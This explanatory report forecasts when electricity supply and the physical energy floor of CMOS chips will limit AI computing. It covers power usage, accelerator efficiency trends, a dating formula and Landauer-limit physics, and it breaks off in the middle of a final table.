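# When Will Energy Limits Bind AI Hardware? Forecasting With Uncertain Demand and Possible Hardware Shifts

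## What counts as an energy limit, and how to put a date on one

Energy limits on AI hardware are the points at which electricity restricts how much computing artificial intelligence (AI) can use. There are two kinds. One is a shortage of electric power at data centres, the buildings where the chips run, which already delays some projects. The other is the minimum energy that, by the laws of physics, a chip of today's type needs for a calculation. Chips now on sale use far more than that. Two forecasters who mean different limits can give dates a decade apart, and both may be right.

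The worry is how fast AI's power use is growing. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the power that AI draws worldwide at tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, comparable with the peak demand of New York State. In the United States, AI still accounts for only a few percent of yearly electricity use, less than air conditioning, but the power needs of AI data centres have roughly doubled every year.

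### What the electricity does

AI models use computing in two phases, training and inference. During training, a computer processes vast amounts of text or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Ostrovsky gives about 10^26 FLOP for training a recent leading language model. During inference, the finished model answers users' questions, using roughly 10^14 FLOP per answer, so one training run takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion answers. A hundred-word message to a free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. Training the final version of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

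Training keeps servers busy most of the time, whereas inference demand follows users' habits, and operators have to install enough servers for the busiest hours. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that training servers run at 80% of capacity on average and that inference servers will reach only 20% by 2030. They lowered the inference figure from 40% on the advice of industry experts. Almost no measured data exist to check either number.

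Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). A central processing unit (CPU) handles a wide range of general tasks, while a GPU does many calculations at the same time (Singh 2026, *What are dark GPUs*). That suits AI, whose arithmetic splits easily into parallel pieces. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) does a similar job, and chips of this kind are called accelerators. Nearly all of them, like nearly all other digital chips, consist of complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) transistors, tiny switches that lose a little energy as heat each time they flip.

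### Joules and watts, gigawatts and terawatt-hours

A joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. Nvidia's H100, a GPU that went on sale in 2022, has a rated power of 700 watts in Epoch AI's sales data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives its top speed as 989.4 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Dividing speed by power gives an energy efficiency of about 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule, which is the same as FLOP per second per watt because the seconds cancel. Arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less energy, so a chip's efficiency looks far better in 4-bit operations than in 16-bit operations.

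Fleets of machines are measured in larger units. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts and measures power at a given moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours and measures electricity used over a period. Drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh. Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to use 649 TWh in 2030, an average of 74 GW. They also convert this to 148 GW of grid connections, because data centres use only around half of their connection on average, with the rest covering redundancy and maintenance. Both gigawatt figures are correct and describe the same forecast.

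Not all of that power reaches a computer. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power of its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1 would mean that cooling, lighting and electrical losses used no power. Published values differ partly because they measure different things. Smith and colleagues estimate a yearly average of 1.145 for American facilities that house AI equipment. Epoch AI uses 1.4 for large AI data centres at full load, the relevant figure for sizing a power connection. The Uptime Institute (2025), a data-centre research body, puts the worldwide average for data centres of every kind at around 1.6.

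### Two limits, and what it means for one to bind

The power-supply limit is the most electric power that AI data centres can obtain at a given time. It depends on power stations, grid connections and equipment such as transformers and turbines, and it rises as people build more of them. The CMOS floor is the least energy per operation that digital CMOS chips could reach in practice. Building more power stations does not change this floor, and only computing on a different physical basis could go below it.

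A limit binds when relaxing it would change how much computing gets built or used. Suppose a site has a 100-megawatt connection and its owner has bought 70,000 H100s. Each GPU needs about 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, so the site can run about 58,000 of them. The power-supply limit binds, because another ten megawatts would let the owner switch on nearly 6,000 idle chips, while buying more GPUs would add no computing. The CMOS floor does not bind. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best attainable efficiency is roughly 200 times that of 2023 processors, but if the true figure were 400 times, the site could still run only about 58,000 of its GPUs.

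Large companies have described this situation. In November 2025 TechRadar reported a podcast interview in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company had chips in inventory "that I can't plug in". He blamed a lack of power and of finished buildings close to it, not the supply of chips. A year later Singh, citing internal emails seen by Business Insider, wrote that Amazon's cloud division was storing some of its new Nvidia systems in warehouses until power infrastructure was ready. The industry calls such hardware "dark GPUs". These cases are good evidence that the supply of powered sites binds at some companies. They are weaker evidence of a general electricity shortage, because GPUs can also sit unused in an unfinished building or a badly designed system.

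An energy limit can also be close without binding. The International Energy Agency (IEA) lists grid connections, chips, manufacturing capacity and capital as in short supply, and it expects a shortage of the fast memory that accelerators need to last at least until the end of 2027. Where memory runs out first, more electricity would not lead to more computing. The date when an energy limit binds therefore depends partly on whether another shortage stops growth first.

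### From computing to power

The power that data centres need at full load follows from an identity:

power = (compute per second ÷ efficiency) × PUE

Dividing compute in FLOP per second by efficiency in FLOP per joule gives power in watts. This holds by definition, so any error comes from the inputs. Efficiency is the easiest to get wrong, because it has to cover all the computing equipment, not just the accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that a server in a leading AI data centre needs 1.53 times the power of the GPUs inside it, and that network switches and other machines raise this by a further factor of 1.14. A PUE of 1.4 brings the total to 2.44 times the power of the GPUs, so the GPUs themselves use about 40% of the site's electricity. These factors come largely from Nvidia's specifications for one system, the GB200, and real sites will vary. With these factors, using the H100's own 1.4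 trillion FLOP per joule and correcting only for PUE would give a power figure more than 40% too low.

Worldwide totals allow a rough check of the identity. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At 700 watts each, 20 million H100s draw 14 GW. The server and network factors raise that to 24 GW, and PUE raises it to 34 GW. Epoch AI estimates about 30 GW for the same date by multiplying the number sold of each type of chip by its rated power and then by 2.5. The first estimate is higher because H100 equivalents measure operations per second, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains, and newer chips do the same number of operations per second with less power than an H100. Both estimates use the same sales data, so their agreement tests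 the arithmetic more than the data.

### The dating formula

Let compute grow by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor h. If PUE stays constant, the identity makes power grow by g ÷ h each year, and after t years power stands at P_now × (g ÷ h)^t. Setting this equal to a ceiling P_max and taking logarithms of both sides gives the time until power reaches the ceiling:

years to the limit = ln(P_max ÷ P_now) ÷ (ln g − ln h)

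The numerator measures how much room is left below the power ceiling, and the denominator measures how much faster compute grows than efficiency. If efficiency grew at least as fast as compute, power would never reach the ceiling. Treating PUE as constant makes little difference, because PUE cannot fall below 1. Even a perfect building would cut power by a factor of 1.4 only once, which would delay the limit by about half a year when power doubles annually.

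This example uses round numbers for illustration, and no forecast depends on them. It starts from Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW at the end of 2025 and assumes that compute grows 2.8-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, so power doubles yearly. The ceiling is an arbitrary 240 GW. For comparison, all of American industry averaged 120 GW in 2025, according to Ostrovsky. The ceiling is eight times the starting point, so power reaches it after three doublings, at the end of 2028. If efficiency stopped improving while compute kept growing at the same rate, power would grow 2.8-fold a year and reach the ceiling in about two years.

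| Case | Years to the ceiling |
|---|---|
| Illustration: 30 GW to 240 GW, compute ×2.8, efficiency ×1.4 a year | 3.0 |
| Efficiency stops improving | 2.0 |
| Compute grows ×2.5 a year | 3.6 |
| Compute grows ×3.3 a year | 2.4 |
| Ceiling of 480 GW | 4.0 |
| Start from 24 GW | 3.3 |

The growth rates are close to published ones. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40% more efficient each year. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's total AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025 and has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022. In a newer Epoch AI estimate, quarterly additions have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The formula uses the growth of the total, which follows the pace of additions with a delay.

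The starting value is uncertain. Epoch AI's 30 GW assumes that every chip sold is installed and running at full power. If installation takes one quarter, the equivalent of perhaps 16 million H100s was running at the end of 2025 instead of 20 million, which lowers the starting value to about 24 GW. In May 2025, the Uptime Institute projected that computing equipment serving generative AI would consume 5 GW by the end of that year. This figure covers only one class of AI and excludes idle capacity. With Uptime's PUE of 1.3, it becomes 6.5 GW, and the formula would then give more than five years to reach 240 GW. That answer would be wrong if the ceiling refers to capacity, because the starting value and the ceiling must both measure capacity or both measure consumption.

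The ceiling also grows, which delays the date when demand reaches it. Its growth rate, expressed as a logarithm, is subtracted from the denominator of the fraction. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reports an analysis by the insurance broker Howden in which data centres' power demand grows 19% a year and the grid grows 2%. Ceiling growth of 2% a year would lengthen the three years in the illustration by about a month, while growth of 20% would lengthen them to four years. The growth of the whole grid is a poor guide to the ceiling for AI, because AI companies can outbid other users or build their own gas plants, and the power available to them can then grow much faster than the total.

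The date of the CMOS floor can be estimated the same way, using the efficiency gap instead of the power gap. If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, a 200-fold gap closes about sixteen years after 2023. Reaching the floor also affects the power limit, because once chips can improve no further, h falls to 1 and any increase in computing needs a proportional increase in power.

All these calculations assume that growth continues undisturbed until it reaches the limit. Real shortages develop gradually, through longer queues for grid connections and higher prices, and they slow the growth of compute well before the total supply runs out. Compute and efficiency also affect each other, because more efficient chips make computing cheaper and people may respond by using more of it. A result of three years is best read as the time by which at least one of the assumed trends must change.

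Every term in the formula is uncertain, and different evidence helps estimate each one. Chip measurements and transistor physics help estimate how fast efficiency will grow and how long that growth can last. Demand models help estimate how fast compute will grow, and observations of the build-out help estimate the current power level and the ceiling. Past hardware changes and laboratory work on new devices help estimate the chance that efficiency will leave its trend altogether.

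## Measured efficiency: how fast AI chips have been improving

Computers have become more energy-efficient since the first electronic ones were built. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, compiled records of machines from ENIAC, announced in 1946, to the laptops and servers of 2009. The number of calculations a machine could do per kilowatt-hour at full load doubled every 1.57 years over the whole period, or about 55% growth a year. Engineers call this trend Koomey's law. It continued through the change from vacuum tubes to transistors and the later move to microprocessors.

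Progress slowed after 2000. Jonathan Koomey reexamined the same data and reported in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that efficiency had since doubled every 2.6 years, a gain of about 31% a year. Ten years at the old rate give an 83-fold gain, compared with 14-fold at the new rate. Data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 almost exactly matched the slower rate. Both rates describe machines at full load, which office computers rarely reach but AI training servers come close to much of the time.

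### Dennard scaling and its end

The usual explanation for the slowdown is the end of Dennard scaling, the practice of lowering a transistor's voltage in step with its size so that power per unit of chip area stays constant. The energy a transistor uses to switch is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) times the square of the voltage. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage to 0.7 of their former values, capacitance also falls to 0.7, so the energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.7², about a third. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as often, so the chip does almost three times as much work at the same power.

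If the voltage stays the same, the energy per switch falls only to 0.7 of its previous value. A chip with twice the transistors, each running 1.4 times faster, then needs twice the power. Chipmakers reached this point in the early 2000s. *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month* (Koomey, 2017) dates it to about 2000, and other accounts put it nearer 2005. Power then rose until it reached the limits of cooling, and designers could no longer run every transistor on a chip at once (UC Santa Cruz course slides, 2019).

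Transistors kept shrinking anyway, so designers had more of them than they could run at full speed. Yu and Wentzlaff (2026), in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, describe this combination as the opportunity for specialised chips, which use the spare transistors for one kind of calculation to gain speed and efficiency. AI accelerators are the most important of these chips.

### The current rate for accelerators

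Published estimates of how fast accelerators' energy efficiency has improved range from 26% to 55% a year. The lowest comes from an early Epoch AI study, which put the doubling time for machine-learning GPUs at 3.0 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) raised the estimate to a doubling every two years for leading GPUs and TPUs. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives 30–40% a year and describes the gains as uneven and gradually slowing. The IEA calculated this range from Epoch AI's data, so it is not an independent check.

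Two other groups built their own datasets and found faster growth. Coroamă, Dumbravă and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Efficiency of Servers*, averaged each year's data-centre GPUs and TPUs and found growth of 49% a year. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found 55% a year for Nvidia's best GPU of each year.

| Source | Chips and period | Number format | Growth per year |
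|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early study | Machine-learning GPUs, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 26% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading GPUs and TPUs | 16-bit for the chips it names | 40% |
| IEA | 14 Nvidia and Google chips, 2016–2025 | Not stated | 30–40% |
| Coroamă and colleagues | Yearly average of data-centre GPUs and TPUs, 2014–2024 | 16-bit | 49% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia's top GPU each year, 2007–2025 | 16-bit, but 32-bit before 2016 | 55% |

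The number format explains a good part of the spread in the estimates. Chips store each number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits, and Nvidia's recent designs favour formats with fewer bits. The choice of chips also matters, since Epoch AI's early study included gaming cards, which Coroamă and colleagues left out.

A single jump accounts for much of the faster rates. In December 2017 Nvidia released the V100, its first GPU with tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step. Coroamă and colleagues calculate that its 16-bit efficiency was 5.5 times that of the P100, released a year and a half earlier. The average efficiency they report rose 55-fold between 2014 and 2024. Without the V100 jump, the gain would be about tenfold, or 26% a year. Allowing for the ordinary progress that would have happened in those eighteen months anyway raises this to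 roughly 30%, close to Koomey's rate for ordinary computers after 2000.

All of these accelerator figures use the top speeds and rated powers in manufacturers' specifications, not measured power. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that a GPU can hold its top speed only briefly before it overheats, and they cite a textbook estimate that rated power is often about two-thirds of the maximum draw. If these errors stay about the same from one generation to the next, they affect estimates of efficiency more than estimates of its growth.

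Memory is a more serious problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch the numbers it multiplies, grew only 19% a year per watt for the same top GPUs. Over ten years that is a sixfold gain, against roughly 80-fold for 16-bit arithmetic per watt. Work that moves a lot of data therefore gains much less than the growth in arithmetic per watt would imply. According to the IEA, memory access and communication between chips take a growing share of the energy that AI systems use.

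Evidence on the newest chips is thin. Coroamă and colleagues give about 2.5 trillion FLOP per joule for Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell generation, around 1.8 times the H100. Inside Nvidia's GB200, each Blackwell has a rated power of 1,200 watts, which lowers the figure to about 2.1 trillion and the gain to 1.5 times. AMD (2026) estimates that its systems had become four times as efficient by mid-2026, ahead of its target of three times. This is the company's own estimate for a whole rack and includes software improvements, so it does not belong in the table. The most useful independent resource is the MIT Processor Database, released in November 2026. *MIT processor database just released* (Koomey, 2026) describes it as covering both CPUs and GPUs. The trend that Koomey shows from it, a slowdown in the number of transistors per CPU, ends in 2025.

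### Where the gains came from

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), the slides of a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, compares the inference performance of single GPUs. The K20X of 2012 managed about 4 trillion operations a second and the H100 about 4,000 trillion, a thousandfold gain. Dally credits shorter number formats with about a 16-fold improvement, more complex instructions with 12.5-fold and better manufacturing with 2.5-fold. TechPowerUp (2023) reports a further twofold gain from sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. The four factors multiply to 1,000.

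This is a gain in speed per chip, but chips also came to use more power. In data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the rated power of Nvidia's top GPUs grew 8.6% a year, or about 2.3-fold in a decade, so the gain in speed per watt was closer to 400-fold. Without the gains from shorter number formats and sparsity, it was about 14-fold, or 30% a year.

Complex instructions save energy by spreading the overhead of each instruction, such as fetching and decoding it, over many operations. According to slides from a talk at MLSys, a machine-learning conference, the arithmetic for one 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the overhead uses twenty times as much. The overhead falls to 22% of the arithmetic energy for an instruction that multiplies a whole block of 16-bit numbers, and to 16% for a similar instruction on 8-bit integers.

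*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) attributes far more of the improvement to transistors. It uses the datasheets of about 2,600 processors to model how much a chip should improve from its transistors, area and power alone, and counts any remaining improvement as the return on better design. Chips that mine Bitcoin became 510 times faster per unit of area, and transistors explained 307-fold of that, which left only 1.7-fold for design. For GPUs running video games, energy efficiency rose roughly five- to sevenfold in six years, and design contributed at most about 1.5-fold. Design contributed more for neural networks. On reprogrammable chips, its return rose up to sixfold within a few years, although Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected it to level off as the field matured.

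Dally disagrees with Fuchs and Wentzlaff partly because they credit the same gains to different causes. A tensor core uses many transistors, which only a better manufacturing process makes practical. Dally credits the resulting speed to the instruction that uses them, while Fuchs and Wentzlaff credit much of it to the transistors. They also cover different work, since Dally's breakdown concerns neural networks and most of Fuchs and Wentzlaff's 2019 examples do not. Coroamă and colleagues also name smaller circuits as the main driver of efficiency, ahead of memory, though they base this on published research and interviews and did not calculate shares.

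### Which gains can repeat

Shorter numbers are the clearest case of a gain that runs out. Slides published by the ACM, a society for computing professionals, list the speeds of Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020 that uses 400 watts:

| Number format | Trillion operations per second | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 156 | 0.39 |
| 16-bit | 312 | 0.78 |
| 8-bit | 624 | 1.56 |
| 4-bit | 1,248 | 3.12 |

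Each halving of the length of the numbers doubles the efficiency. With sparsity, the 4-bit figure doubles again to 6.24, so the same chip has ratings that differ 16-fold. Nvidia's newest GPUs already work in 4 bits, so only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then to 1. At the same rate, they could raise efficiency at most fourfold. Even that assumes that AI models still give good answers with such coarse numbers, and each step so far has lost some accuracy.

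Comparing chips at different number formats also makes progress look faster than it is. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the claim that AI chips improve about a thousandfold in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues show that this figure comes from comparing the 2016 P100 at 16 bits with a Blackwell chip at 4 bits and with sparsity. At 16 bits and without sparsity, the gain is about 130-fold in performance and about 30-fold in performance per watt.

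The saving from complex instructions is also largely used up. Once overhead is down to 16% of the arithmetic, removing all of it would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.16. Sparsity helps only when at least half of a model's numbers are zero and the zeros fall in a particular pattern. Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrote more generally, in a post for SIGARCH, a group of computer architects, that "optimization gains are non-recurring," meaning that later chips keep a design improvement but don't gain from it again.

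Nvidia has kept finding new ways to improve its GPUs. According to a summary of a 2026 talk by Dally (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, 2026), the gain per GPU was 5,000-fold over twelve years, and most of it did not come from manufacturing. Packaging, one of the newer contributions, joins several chips into one GPU. This raises speed per GPU but does much less for efficiency, because power rises too. Coroamă and colleagues note that putting two Blackwells together doubles both speed and power.

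Better manufacturing has been the most reliable recurring source of gains, since smaller transistors help every design, but it is becoming slower and more expensive. Yu and Wentzlaff modelled the next eight generations of chip manufacturing, starting from today's 3-nanometre process. They found that to keep performance growing at its past rate, chips would need at least 78 times the area and cost at least 117 times as much to make. They suggest stacking circuits in layers and making accelerators less specialised. The CMOS floor sets a final limit on gains from better manufacturing.

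### Energy per task

Everything so far concerns the energy of a single operation. Users care about the energy of a finished task, such as an answer to a question, and that has fallen much faster. The IEA estimates that energy per AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year recently, and Google has reported a 33-fold fall in one year for its own service. A simple identity connects the two measures:

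energy per task = operations per task ÷ operations per joule

If chips' energy efficiency improves 1.4-fold in a year and energy per task falls tenfold over the same year, operations per task must fall about sevenfold. This estimate is rough because chips in use seldom reach their rated efficiency, and better scheduling can bring them closer to it.

Most of the drop in operations comes from software. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), compares three estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a given level of performance shrinks. They put the halving time at six to eight months, which is a three- to fourfold gain each year. At least one of these estimates concerns training, so the figure may not apply exactly to inference.

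Operators also save energy during inference by processing many users' requests together, storing results they can reuse, and having a small model draft text that a larger one checks. They run finished models using numbers with fewer bits than in training, too. This last saving also appears in chip ratings, so multiplying a 4-bit hardware trend by a software trend would count it twice. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026) describes a test that isolates software gains by tracking energy use over a year for the same model on the same hardware.

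The tenfold rate cannot last long. If it continued for five years, a chatbot message that now takes 0.6 watt-hours would take about 0.02 joules, which an H100 uses in 30 microseconds. Using less energy per message also does not mean using less electricity overall, because people are turning to AI uses that need hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request.

In the dating formula, h, the growth of efficiency, should include only gains per operation. Software changes how much computing people want, so g, the growth of compute, already includes its effect. Using the tenfold rate for h would wrongly suggest that power never reaches the ceiling.

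### Extending the trend

Koomey and colleagues wrote in 2011 that they "fully expect those improvements to continue in coming years", with efficiency doubling every year and a half. Their own data showed that the slower rate had already applied for about a decade, but fitting a single line to 63 years of machines hid the change. Del Sozzo and colleagues also fit one constant rate to 18 years of chips, so their 55% cannot show whether progress has slowed recently. The IEA's remark about slowing is therefore worth taking seriously, though the IEA gives no figure.

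Past rates also combine repeatable and one-time gains. In Dally's breakdown, manufacturing alone improved speed 2.5-fold in a decade, or about 10% a year, which would be a sensible pessimistic rate if designers ran out of new ideas. Sustaining 55% a year would require them to keep finding improvements as valuable as tensor cores. The most reasonable central estimate for the next few years is between these rates, at 30–40% a year.

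This uncertainty has less effect on when AI reaches the power-supply limit if compute grows quickly. In the earlier illustration, where compute grows 2.8-fold a year, power reaches the 240 GW ceiling after 2.2 years if efficiency improves 10% a year and after 3.5 years if it improves 55%. If compute only doubled each year, the same two rates would give 3.5 and 8.2 years.

These rates are for new chips. The installed stock lags behind them, but the lag is short while AI is growing quickly. If total computing power grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old at the end of that year.

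Over longer periods the trend is a poor guide. Coroamă and colleagues expect current improvements to continue until 2030 and consider anything beyond five years too uncertain to project. The same range of rates is also far too wide to give a useful date for reaching the CMOS floor, since chips would close the 200-fold gap in 2035 if efficiency improved 55% a year and in 2079 if it improved 10%.

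## Physical theory: how far today's chips are from their floor

Physical theory can estimate where improvement will end, which a trend line alone cannot. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the gap between 2023 processors and the CMOS floor is 200-fold, but anything from 40-fold to 1,000-fold is plausible. Estimating when chips will reach the floor also requires a rate of improvement, which matters at least as much as the size of the gap.

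### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012. The limit exists because a bit has two possible states before erasure and one afterwards, so its entropy falls, and the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy in the form of heat.

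Ordinary logic erases bits constantly. An AND gate turns two bits into one, and an output of 0 could have come from three different input pairs, so the gate loses information about its inputs. A circuit that kept enough information to run backwards could in principle avoid the limit, which is the idea behind reversible computing.

Today's chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. An H100 at full load uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, enough to erase roughly 250 million bits at that limit. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs perhaps 4,800 transistors. If each transistor erased one bit per operation, the limit would allow about 50,000 times the H100's efficiency. CMOS chips can achieve only a small part of that improvement.

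### What a working chip needs on top

Erasing bits at the Landauer limit would be unreliable because of thermal noise. Heat makes electrons move randomly, and the chance that this pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is about e^(-E/kT), or one half for a barrier of kT ln 2. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 gigahertz, so if a tenth of them switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. Keeping thermal errors below one a year then requires a barrier of about 61 kT, or 2.5 × 10^-19 joules, nearly 90 times the Landauer limit.

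Each signal also has to charge the wire that carries it. The energy this takes grows with the wire's length and, as in a transistor, with the square of the voltage. Chipmakers have not meaningfully reduced the capacitance of a centimetre of on-chip wire since at least 2007, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Markov estimated that wires and their signal boosters consume 30–60% of a chip's energy. According to typical figures collected by Ho and colleagues, sending a single bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule), four times as much as the arithmetic of a whole 16-bit operation.

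Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. If an H100's 80 billion transistors leaked as much as older, flat ones, they would waste about 520 watts, most of the chip's rated 700. Chipmakers solved this in the 2010s with FinFETs, transistors whose channel stands up as a fin so that the gate can control it from three sides. At FinFET leakage levels, the same 80 billion transistors would waste about a hundredth of a watt.

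### Adding up the costs

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu treat leakage as negligible and add up the other two costs:

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

E is the energy of one operation. The first term covers transistor switches and the second covers wires. All ranges are for 4-bit arithmetic, which makes the estimate deliberately optimistic.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Q_S | Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
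| N_T | Transistor switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C_L | Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| L | Length of wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| N | Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| V | Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The range for N_T starts from a published 368-transistor circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. The researchers reduce the count to 300 because a designer could merge some parts. About a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a typical cycle, which gives the lower bound of 30. The upper bound allows for ten times as many transistors, to control the calculation and make it reliable, and assumes that few are idle. N has the same range because each switch charges at least one wire.

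Working backwards from the H100's power gives a wire length of about 240 nanometres per transistor, five times the 48-nanometre spacing between gates in a current manufacturing process. The estimate keeps this factor of five and lets the spacing shrink to between 38 nanometres, an industry projection for 2037, and 2.5 nanometres, about the narrowest transistor that physics seems to allow. The capacitance range runs from today's value to a tenth of it, although better insulating materials alone could probably reduce capacitance no more than fourfold.

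The researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every input, calculates the result and repeats this many times. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, would give a range too wide to be useful, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. Within each input's range, equal ratios are equally likely, so a switch energy between 10^-19 and 2 × 10^-19 joules comes up as often as one between 2 × 10^-19 and 4 × 10^-19. The researchers also let the inputs rise and fall together to an unknown degree, since a change that shortens wires might also affect their capacitance. This widened the spread of results.

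The central result is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule at 4 bits. Putting the middle of every range into the formula gives about twice that. The simulation gives a lower figure because a high random draw for either of the formula's two terms is enough to make an operation use a lot of energy. The published range for the wire term alone, 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule, contains an error, because it matches the formula only if the voltage is not squared. The error does not seem to affect the central result, since independent draws with the voltage squared also give about 5 × 10^15.

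To compare this floor with the H100, the researchers converted it to 16 bits. They assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 and got 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about five, so roughly two-thirds of the probability lies between a 40-fold and a 1,000-fold improvement.

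In a summary of the work, Ho and colleagues calculate that, at that floor, the world's primary energy use in 2021 would power about 10^35 operations. That is a billion times the 10^26 operations it takes to train a recent leading language model.

### How solid the inputs are

Engineers have tried harder to lower voltage than any other input. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* (2024), an essay by engineers from Intel, traces its fall from 5 volts in the early 1990s to 1.2 volts around 2005. Progress since then has been slow. Lammers reports good operation below 0.6 volts in the chipmaker TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The obstacle is that a transistor turns off gradually as its gate voltage falls. At room temperature, lowering the gate voltage by 60 millivolts cuts the current at most tenfold, so a swing of 0.3 volts gives an on-off current ratio of at most 100,000. With a swing of 36 millivolts,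 a theoretical minimum for a working switch, the ratio is only about four.

Ho and colleagues reject 36 millivolts as unrealistic for practical chips and set their lower bound at 0.1 volts, partly to include studies that found the most efficient voltage to be near 0.2 volts. Another analysis they cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts. Using 0.5 volts and leaving the other ranges unchanged would cut the room for improvement by about half, to a little under 100-fold. The most optimistic results are the least reliable because they assume no leakage at very low voltages, where leakage matters most.

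Lower voltage also makes transistors slower. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, calculate that conventional circuits at the end of the industry's roadmap would use about a sixth of the energy if they ran at 0.245 volts instead of the standard voltage. The calculation is for chips running slowly enough to give off very little heat. An operator would need many more of them to do the same work, so such savings depend on cheap chips.

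Another objection concerns the conversion from 4 to 16 bits, which assumes that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. This square law is sound for the multiplier itself, since multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16 AND gates and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 256. Real chips do not follow it. The A100's rated efficiency rises only fourfold from 16 bits to 4 bits, not 16-fold. If the floor also changed only in proportion to the number of bits, the efficiency limit at 16 bits would be four times higher, leaving room for about an 800-fold improvement. But the A100's behaviour is weak evidence for more room. It is most likely due to the large share of a chip's energy used to move and store numbers, which grows in proportion to their length. The floor estimate omits most of this energy because it includes data movement only over the short wires inside the arithmetic unit.

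The definition of an operation matters for the same reason. Based on energy figures from Ho and colleagues, reading one 16-bit number from external memory takes about 80 picojoules, over a hundred times what an H100 uses for an average operation. Chips keep their average that low only by using each number many times after fetching it. If memory traffic used a tenth of a chip's energy and never became more efficient, total efficiency could improve at most tenfold, even if arithmetic used no energy.

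In another respect the floor is too strict a limit on efficiency gains, because it assumes chips run at full speed. Epoch AI cites a range of 20–70% of rated speed for machine-learning training. An underused chip still draws much of its power, so better software could raise efficiency in practice even after the hardware stops improving.

The floor also applies to only one kind of machine, because Ho and colleagues exclude analog and optical computing, reversible circuits, chips that calculate inside their memory, and engineered nanomaterials such as carbon-nanotube wires. Some of these could use ordinary CMOS transistors, so a CMOS chip could beat the estimate.

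### From room to dates

If efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year, the dating formula implies that the central estimate of 207-fold room for improvement would last about 16 years from the H100's release, until 2038. Room of 40-fold would last 11 years, and room of 1,000-fold about 21.

| Efficiency growth per year | 40-fold room | 200-fold room | 1,000-fold room |
|---|---|---|---|
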